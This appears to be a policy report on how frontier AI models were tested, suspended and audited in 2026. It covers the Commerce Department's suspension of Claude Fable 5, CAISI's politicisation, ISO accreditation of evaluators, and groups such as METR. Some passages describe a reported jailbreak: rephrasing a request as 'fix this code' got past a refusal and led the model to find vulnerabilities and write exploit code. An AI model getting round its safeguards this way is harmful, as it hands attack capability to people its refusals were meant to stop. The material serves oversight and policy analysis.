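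The order describes the whole scheme as voluntary and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days' access. Trump withdrew it in May because of concerns about competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The law firm also notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

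Officials went through the finished framework with the leading developers on 4 August. That day, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether models can pass or fail the tests, or what a model would have to do to pass.

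### How the government suspended Fable 5

Ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the Department of Commerce required a licence for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

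On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. Business Standard published Bloomberg's account of the letter as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the letter gave no reason for it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

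Lutnick relied on export control law, which exists to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. One of the two provisions he cited covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach a foreign military's intelligence services. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat letting someone use one as an export.

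The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, disputes that this was a jailbreak. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* relays her account that the model refused to review some code with known flaws, and the researchers then simply asked it to fix the code. More than a hundred security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

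Anthropic tested how much the technique added to what attackers could already do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check. Moussouris, who had the report, came to a similar view of how routine the work was.

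The administration's best argument was about how Anthropic reacted to the government's concerns, not how severe the jailbreak was. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business this reaction had led to the controls. An official who learns that a very capable hacking tool has flawed safeguards, and who thinks its maker is dismissing the problem, has a reason to act before measuring how serious it is. That would justify a short suspension, but it does less to justify a letter that gave no reasons and left the company to guess what it had to fix.

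The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. In a post quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The United States had therefore spent two weeks running an approval process for at least one model.

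### Did CAISI's testing play any part?

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the British institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total over several weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Transformer adds that CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline.

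These tests do not seem to have caused or delayed the order. Sexton writes that Amazon took its finding to officials who had not been involved in the earlier evaluations. Transformer describes a contest among the president's advisers, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders, in which CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed but his office's evaluations had little influence. Part of that account rests on unnamed sources, and the government may hold classified evidence that would change it. Still, the most useful fact to establish was whether the technique gave attackers anything that other models did not, and CAISI makes such comparisons. No public record shows that officials waited for one before sending the letter.

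CAISI was more involved in ending the suspension. Fall held technical meetings with the company on the Monday after the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers then tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose supposed failure had led to the suspension. But CAISI has not published its assessment. The decision to lift the controls may have owed more to politics than to testing, since Transformer reports that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

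Even a better-placed CAISI would also have lacked an agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale would give testers something to measure against, but the developers are again writing the requirement themselves.

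### What voluntary access has delivered

Voluntary access has brought in more developers than its critics expected. By May 2026, all five leading American developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and several had similar agreements with Britain. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together.

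It is harder to say how voluntary the American arrangement is. Two weeks after the Fable letter, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. Semafor called the reviews under the June order "nominally voluntary". After Anthropic got its models back, it promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and a large allocation of computing power. The company had cooperated for almost two years before the suspension, so fear cannot fully explain its cooperation. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product has a strong reason to agree to the government's next request.

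The American record is therefore poor evidence that companies will give access to a tester with no power behind it. Britain is better evidence because its government has no comparable way to switch off a model. Companies have given British testers real access, but the White House reportedly asked in September that new models be withheld, which showed how insecure that access was.

Cooperation did not protect Anthropic either. The company had submitted Fable 5 to testers from two governments, but it lost the model three days after launch because of a report from another source. Voluntary testing gave it no certificate to rely on and no right to a hearing. This may explain why Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. After June, Anthropic could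 reasonably prefer a statutory rule to action by letter, even though a developer would normally be expected to resist such a power.

### Having no powers did not keep CAISI out of politics

CAISI's experience in 2026 is strong evidence against the hope that politicians will leave a purely technical body alone because it decides nothing they care about. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. According to Tom's Hardware, he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director.

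CAISI then lost control over publication. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, was among those who objected. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), his office argues that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure models.

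The pause has not stopped the centre from publishing altogether. Its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so either the pause began after that report or it has exceptions. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guidance, which recommends using independent external auditors. But the centre has largely stopped publishing judgements of particular American models, which a neutral tester exists to provide.

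By autumn the White House was taking over the centre's management as well. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior officials from the centre would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear officials will soften findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

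The second view deserves some weight, because closeness to power seems to have helped the British institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer lists such links among the reasons for the institute's influence across government. CAISI lacked that closeness in June, when the people making the decision hardly needed to consult it. Distance from ministers can therefore limit an institute's influence, even if it protects the institute's credibility.

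Making CAISI a regulator would not necessarily have made it safer from political control. Officials would have had more reason to control a body with real powers, and Sexton warns that giving CAISI authority over releases could invite the same White House interference. But its lack of powers did not protect it either. Officials chose its director, decided what it could publish and changed whom it reported to. They could do this because no statute prevented them, and none of it depended on what CAISI could do to companies. Its position inside the Commerce Department made matters worse, because the secretary who signed the Fable letter also ran the department, which put testing and enforcement under the same person even though they were separate jobs.

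The administration has meanwhile begun to rely on private evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Private auditors would be harder for the White House to silence than a government office, but the companies will choose and pay them, and CAISI has no legal authority to decide whether they are any good.

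## How does accreditation of auditors work, and where could a safety institute fit?

Many countries already have an organisation that vouches for laboratories and certifiers. In Britain, the government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the sole national accreditor. UKAS follows international standard 17011 (ISO/IEC, 2017). Under this standard, an accreditor judges whether an organisation is competent to do particular tasks, so accrediting a laboratory for blood tests does not accredit it for water tests.

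### An accreditation, step by step

Suppose a small firm that tests AI models for hacking ability wants UKAS to accredit it. Under UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, the process would go roughly like this:

1. **Application.** The firm pays a fee, describes how it manages its work, and lists the exact tests for which it wants recognition. This list is its "scope". If UKAS has never accredited that kind of test, it may have to set up a development project first, which takes longer and costs more.
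2. **Document review.** UKAS reads the firm's papers, decides how many days the assessment needs and picks a team. The firm has ten working days to object to a team member, for example because of a conflict of interest. It can also ask for a trial visit, at which UKAS points out gaps but may not advise on how to fill them.
3. **Assessment on site.** At least two assessors interview staff, check records and follow pieces of past work through from start to finish.
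4. **Watching real work.** The assessors observe the firm's staff carrying out a test, preferably a live one.
5. **Decision.** The firm gets up to three months to show that it has corrected any faults. Someone at UKAS who was not on the team then decides, and UKAS publishes the scope.
6. **Surveillance.** UKAS returns after about six months and then every year, sometimes unannounced. In the fourth year it reassesses the firm before renewing the accreditation.
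7. **Suspension or withdrawal.** UKAS can narrow the scope, suspend the accreditation or withdraw it. Under ISO/IEC 17011, evidence of fraud obliges an accreditor to begin withdrawal.

Watching an evaluator do real work would be the hardest step of accreditation to arrange in frontier AI. Under ISO/IEC 17011, an evaluator that works on a client's premises should have a contract that obliges the client to admit the accreditor too. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have to let assessors from UKAS watch a test of an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off. A developer could refuse, because British law doesn't oblige it to admit even the evaluator. UKAS could instead watch the evaluator test a public model. That would show whether the staff know their methods, but not how they cope when a developer gives them four days and limited access.

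A testing laboratory's scope of accreditation normally names the products it tests, the characteristics it measures and, where appropriate, the methods it uses. AI testers change their methods within months, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. ISO/IEC 17011 allows a "flexible scope", under which a laboratory can change its methods as long as it stays within the competence the accreditor has confirmed. This would suit AI testing, but the accreditor would have to trust the tester's judgement between visits.

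Accreditation also doesn't guarantee any particular report. Assessors look at samples, and UKAS commits to covering each accredited activity only once every four years. A firm could work carefully during an assessment and cut corners later for a client in a hurry.

### Which standard applies to whom?

ISO and the IEC have written a separate standard for each kind of organisation in the system.

| Job | Standard | What it might involve in AI |
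|---|---|---|
| Accrediting others | ISO/IEC 17011 | Deciding whether a firm is competent to test models |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measuring how often a model breaks into a practice network |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examining how well a developer protects its models from theft |
| Certifying products and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Attesting that an AI product meets stated requirements |
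| Certifying management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Attesting that a company's procedures for managing AI meet a standard |
| Running proficiency tests | ISO/IEC 17043 | Giving several testers the same model and comparing their results |

It isn't obvious which of these standards a frontier evaluator should apply under. The laboratory standard works best for a defined method that gives much the same result whoever uses it. An automated set of hacking challenges could qualify. The standard is harder to apply to a team that spends two weeks trying to trick a model, because the result depends on how inventive the team is. The inspection standard allows more professional judgement and may suit this work better.

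Accreditors also assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011, using assessors from other countries. Those that pass agree to treat each other's decisions as equivalent, a principle UKAS describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Two international associations used to run these arrangements, one mainly for laboratories and inspectors and the other for certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced both with a single worldwide arrangement (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026).

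Mutual recognition is attractive to frontier developers because they could avoid repeating a test for every government that asked. But the arrangement binds accreditors, not regulators, so an American regulator could agree that a British laboratory is competent and still demand a different test. Developers would therefore avoid little repeat testing until governments agreed on what to test.

EU law also limits each member state to one accreditor, according to European Accreditation, the association of national accreditors. If a country had several, an auditor rejected by one could apply to a more lenient one.

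### What can a company have certified in AI?

The best-established AI certificate covers a company's procedures. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. A certifier checks that the company has such a system and follows it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the skills and methods certifiers need for this work.

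UKAS can accredit a certifier using ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006, and the certifier can then certify a developer against 42001. None of the three has to test a model for dangerous abilities. A developer could hold a valid certificate and release a model that helps people break into networks, provided that the developer had assessed the risk by its own procedure and accepted it.

BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It reported that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises doubts about independence. BSI sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001 itself, so it gains if customers distrust certifiers without credentials. Its worry is still reasonable, because customers have little means of telling whether a certificate reflects a careful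 audit.

Certifiers have recently begun to focus more on individual products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three services that BSI announced in October 2026. One tests finished applications such as chatbots for correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language. Another certifies how well a developer manages the risks of a particular product. The third covers biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. None tests for the abilities that most concern safety institutes, such as breaking into hardened networks.

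The biometric service also shows that an auditor can be accredited without having legal permission to issue certificates. In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA announced that the Dutch national accreditor had accredited it to assess the same kinds of biometric system. By October it had not announced the separate official designation it would need to issue the certificates the AI Act requires. BSI was still seeking designation too, and was offering its service as a pilot to help companies prepare.

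Practitioners disagree about how much accreditation would achieve. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance for *Going pro?*. The interviewees supported accreditation but disagreed about who should grant it, and some feared that standards would narrow what an assessor looks at. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, warns in a report that overly strict credentials could shrink the supply of evaluators. That risk is real in frontier AI, because few firms have the long record of similar work that an accreditor might require. NTIA suggests that openness about an auditor's methods may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. But outsiders need expertise to judge published methods, and many of a frontier evaluator's methods are too dangerous to publish.

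### Can an institute that tests models also accredit testers?

ISO/IEC 17011 forbids an accreditor, and every other part of the same legal entity, from offering any service that affects the accreditor's impartiality. The standard's examples include testing, inspection, certification, consultancy, running proficiency tests and producing reference materials (samples with known properties that laboratories use to check their work).

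The British institute and the security firm Irregular both tested GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability. If the institute also decided whether Irregular kept its accreditation, it would have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging an organisation that does the same work. It might mark the firm down for using different methods, or for publishing a result that embarrassed the institute. Consultancy creates a related conflict, because an accreditor that had helped a firm write its procedures would later be assessing its own advice.

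The institute competes with private evaluators for developers' time and for access to their models before release, both of which are scarce. A defender of the institute might argue that it is not a competitor because it has no commercial interest in winning clients. This helps its case a little, but the standard's list doesn't distinguish paid testing from free testing.

A parliament could still tell an institute to accredit evaluators, because ISO/IEC 17011 is not a law. Doing so would probably mean giving up mutual recognition, since accreditors in different countries assess each other against this standard. A credential recognised only in Britain would be worth much less to firms that hope to serve developers and governments in several countries.

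An accreditor can still comply if it is only linked to a testing body, because the standard treats that arrangement more leniently. The two need different top management, different people making the accreditation decisions, clearly different names and logos, and effective barriers against influence on the outcome. Government accreditors count as legal entities because of their status within government, so a government can meet these conditions without creating a company.

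NIST has for years both done technical work in its own laboratories and housed an accreditor, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). NVLAP (2011) explains how the two are kept separate. NVLAP's chief makes the accreditation decisions or delegates them to NVLAP's own managers. The chief reports to NIST's director, but the managers in between have no direct part in the process. NIST scientists often serve as assessors, but they take no part in the final decision. Another NIST office trains state measurement laboratories and helps them meet the standard that NVLAP applies, so NVLAP keeps that office's staff out of those laboratories' assessments.

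NVLAP wrote that account under an earlier edition of the standard, which had nearly the same conditions, and a newer handbook by NIST (2020) states that NVLAP still meets ISO/IEC 17011. The arrangement depends on senior officials not interfering in accreditation decisions. That is a fairly safe assumption when NVLAP accredits laboratories that test wood products, but it is less safe for frontier AI, since officials interfered with CAISI, which is also part of NIST, in 2026. ISO/IEC 17011 requires that an accreditor's decisions not need outside approval. An accreditor of AI evaluators would need a statute to protect that independence, because formal separation within the agency would not have stopped those officials.

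### Four positions for an institute

An institute can supply reference tests and proficiency trials that help show which evaluators are competent, while another body accredits them. In a proficiency trial, an organiser gives several laboratories the same or similar items to test and compares their results against criteria set in advance. A chemist, for example, might send out water samples containing a known amount of lead. For AI, an institute could give evaluators the same model and the same practice network.

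The British institute already knows what result to expect from GPT-6.2 Astra on one such test, Zero Energy, which the model beat every time. If a firm ran Astra on the same network and reported that the model could not get in, the most likely explanation would be that the firm's prompts or tools were too weak. Document checks and site visits would be less likely than the test to reveal that weakness.

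Zero Energy would no longer work as a trial, since every firm can read the results. The institute would need new networks with unpublished answers, which take months to build. Developers would also have to let outside firms use their models with the safeguards off. An easier trial might use an openly available model that the institute had secretly trained to hide a harmless ability, to see which evaluators found it.

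A safety institute could advise an accreditor by lending it technical experts, whom ISO/IEC 17011 allows accreditors to use under an assessor's supervision. UKAS knows how to run an accreditation but presumably has few people who can judge whether a firm has tested a frontier model thoroughly enough. NIST's laboratories have long helped in this way, and NVLAP's *Working to Strengthen the U.S. Economy* (2010) describes their collaborations.

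The institute could probably take up this role the quickest, because it needs no new body and would let the institute keep testing. But frontier testing is a small field, so an adviser may have worked for the applicant or one of its rivals, and would have to declare it. The adviser would also learn the applicant's confidential methods and then return to a team that does similar work. UKAS would not have to follow the advice.

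A safety institute could own the certification scheme. The owner chooses the requirements and tests, how often certifiers must repeat the tests, and which changes to a model make a certificate lapse. Private certifiers then apply the scheme, and an accreditor checks the certifiers. The institute would have much more influence as owner than as an adviser, because every certifier would have to use its tests.

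A safety institute would also have to state what counts as a pass, which the British institute has avoided since its founding. It could start with narrow requirements, such as requiring developers to run certain tests with a stated amount of effort before release, but it would still have to defend them.

**Becoming the accreditor** would give an institute direct power over who may claim to be competent, but this option has the greatest drawbacks. The institute would have to stop testing or split in two, and the accrediting half could not run proficiency trials either. In Britain, it would also take over part of the role of UKAS, the sole national accreditor. An institute exists because few people can test frontier models well, so it makes little sense to move some of them into a unit that isn't allowed to test. Supplying proficiency trials and advising UKAS would make better use of these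 people, although an institute that did both would have to keep its trial staff out of UKAS's decisions.

NIST's experience shows how such positions work in practice. Two American programmes use accredited private laboratories but put the final decisions in different places.

| Job | Cryptographic modules | Voting machines |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the requirements | NIST | Election Assistance Commission, with NIST's advice |
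| Assesses the laboratories | NVLAP, part of NIST | NVLAP, part of NIST |
| Accredits the laboratories | NVLAP | Election Assistance Commission |
| Tests the product | Private laboratory | Private laboratory |
| Issues the certificate | NIST and a Canadian partner agency | Election Assistance Commission |

### Cryptographic modules and the cost of checking every report

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data in a product such as a phone or a server. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules that the Cryptographic Module Validation Program has validated. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages of validation. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against the federal standard, now called FIPS 140-3. The laboratory then sends the government its report and a signed letter recommending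 validation. Government reviewers read the report, return it with comments and can ask for more tests. When they are satisfied, the programme issues a certificate.

The laboratory's verdict is therefore only a recommendation. This keeps control with the government and gives a manufacturer less reason to look for a lenient laboratory, because the reviewers can still reject a weak report.

But the reviewers became a bottleneck. The programme began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022, and by February 2024 it had validated only 19, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. That month, in response to the delay, it decided to allow provisional certificates for modules that had been waiting since before 2024. *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, points out that these certificates last two years and rest on a less rigorous review.

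The provisional certificates did not clear the backlog. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025, only seven validations in August and September, and roughly 15 people working across the programme. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years, but the programme was aiming to have no queue by mid-2026. The list was shrinking by August 2026, from 226 modules on 3 August to 196 on 22 August, according to the daily copies in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*. Some of the listed modules were under active review, so not all of them were waiting in the queue.

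Modules can wait months on the list for a review to start. One Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the list, 329 of them waiting for a review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Another sec-certs record shows that an Intel module waited for 250 of at least 341 days. These figures exclude the laboratory's own testing. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000, though this is an analyst's estimate and may not reflect the latest reforms.

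Laboratories and consultants have a commercial interest in faster certificates, but the government agrees with their complaint. NIST (2025) calls its own process "heavily manual" and out of step with how fast the industry develops and releases products. On its page about automating the programme, NIST also explains that a security patch can change a module enough to invalidate its certification. Users must then choose between the certified version and the patched one.

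Both problems would be worse for AI. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months of 2026, so a certificate that took a year would be issued after most customers had switched to a newer model. Developers also change safeguards on models already in use, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5, so an AI scheme would have to specify which changes require a new test. An institute that reviewed every evaluator's report would need many reviewers, which CAISI could hardly afford.

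NIST is trying to save reviewers' time by having laboratories submit test evidence in a standard form that software can check. NIST's *New Publication* invited comments on a draft guide until June 2026. AI evaluations are already mostly software, so a similar system could check that an evaluator ran the tests it reported and counted the results correctly. Judging whether the evaluator had tried hard enough would be much harder to automate.

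### Voting machines and a separate commission

Congress gave NIST a smaller part in the testing of voting machines. NVLAP includes voting systems in its list of programmes, on NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP)* page, but the final decisions belong to the Election Assistance Commission, which Congress created in the Help America Vote Act of 2002. The act divides the work as follows:

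1. NIST evaluates private laboratories and sends the commission a list of those it recommends.
2. The commission votes on whether to accredit each one. If it accepts a laboratory that NIST did not recommend, it must publish its reasons.
3. An accredited laboratory tests a manufacturer's machine against the commission's guidelines.
4. The commission decides whether to certify the machine.
5. NIST keeps the laboratories under review and can recommend that the commission revoke an accreditation, which again takes a vote.

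This is close to the adviser's position, except that the law makes the advice awkward to ignore. The arrangement suits a subject as contested as elections. The commission has four seats, split equally between the two main parties, and needs three votes to act, so neither party can accredit a laboratory alone. If a losing candidate attacks a voting machine, the commission has to defend the certificate, while NIST has to defend only its opinion of the laboratory.

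The commission can also fail to act. For about four years from December 2010, it had too few members to vote. Its staff could go on certifying machines against the existing guidelines, but the commissioners could not accredit a new laboratory or adopt new guidelines, whatever NIST advised. Four years without new requirements would be more serious for frontier AI than it was for voting machines, because evaluators would be left testing for the dangers of models that nobody used any more.

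The voting machine programme fits the British institute better than the other one does. The institute has always declined to certify models, and it could recommend evaluators without changing that policy or reading every report they wrote. Who should take the commission's place is a separate question. But NIST doesn't test voting machines for certification, so its results cannot contradict those of a laboratory it has recommended. A safety institute would still be testing the same models as the evaluators, and sooner or later it would find a danger that one of them had missed. It would then have to decide whether to report the evaluator, knowing that this would make its own recommendation look bad too.

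## Who are the third-party evaluators, and what do they still lack?

An accreditor of frontier AI evaluators would have few applicants. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private auditors. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, he estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Most third-party evaluators are non-profits. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and CNBC (2026) reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Apollo Research and Transluce are other small evaluators. SecureBio focuses on biological dangers, and Redwood Research, like METR, focuses on loss of control.

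Commercial testers include Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI, which measures how well models do the work of particular industries. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Assurance and certification firms such as BSI and DEKRA are much older, but they have mostly checked procedures and ordinary products rather than models' most dangerous abilities. The consulting firm Accenture is moving into frontier AI work through Faculty, its specialist AI business.

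METR's income has risen quickly, though the usual comparison exaggerates the rise. Its *Updates* entry of 14 August 2026 reports commitments of around $71 million over six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in total contributions in METR's US tax filing for 2024. But donors may pay a commitment over several years, while the tax figure covers only one year. In October 2024, for example, METR announced a single commitment of about $17 million (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024), more than the total contributions it recorded for that year.

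In October 2026 Anthropic listed four good conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An evaluator needs the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, financial and operational independence from the company, enough access to see how the company trains and protects its models, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Some of Anthropic's own evaluators don't meet all of them. Anthropic pays Accenture, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

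### Money from someone other than the audited company

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with some support from the British AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers. It had raised $7.5 million at its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, regards these donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may well be right about them, but people with savings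 in a developer's shares could also lose money from a harsh audit.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company. Developers give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

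Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation.

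These rules deal with the crude forms of corruption, but they can't stop a client from hiring a more agreeable evaluator next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). This is hearsay from unnamed evaluators, and it doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding. There is better evidence from other industries, including experiments, on what happens when the audited company pays.

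Accenture's position is more awkward than Apollo's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, citing the work's urgency, while another part of Accenture helps sell Anthropic's tools to businesses. Accenture could therefore lose sales as well as the evaluation contract if it produced a damning evaluation. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

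The usual remedy is a common fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a pool to cover evaluators' fees. Anthropic also says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. But a pool would not achieve much if each developer still chose its own evaluator, because an evaluator could lose work by being strict. Whoever runs the fund would therefore have to assign the evaluators too.

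Brundage also expects insurers to demand audits. Insurers are promising customers because they lose money when an audit misses a danger. But they will care only about losses they have agreed to cover, and some have excluded harm from AI altogether.

### Access by invitation

Developers decide how long an outside evaluator gets with a new model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it then received four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

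METR once had to correct the impression that it held a formal oversight role, explaining in a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its evaluations were informal pilots and that developers had not committed to giving it access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

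Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and publish only with approval. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is on the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

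Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work but not the authority behind it, because a bank cannot remove an examiner, who works for a regulator, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR was meanwhile working on a separate project at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, to find out how fast the company's models were improving and how much AI was contributing to that. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use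 of AI, but was even less sure of that figure.

Nobody outside the company could have done this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, apart from a single jump. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

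Readers cannot check the reasoning, though. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). One redacted part concerned possible obstacles to further progress. METR saw no evidence of a major one over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident in the conclusion, so a second opinion would help here.

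Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that an account of what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

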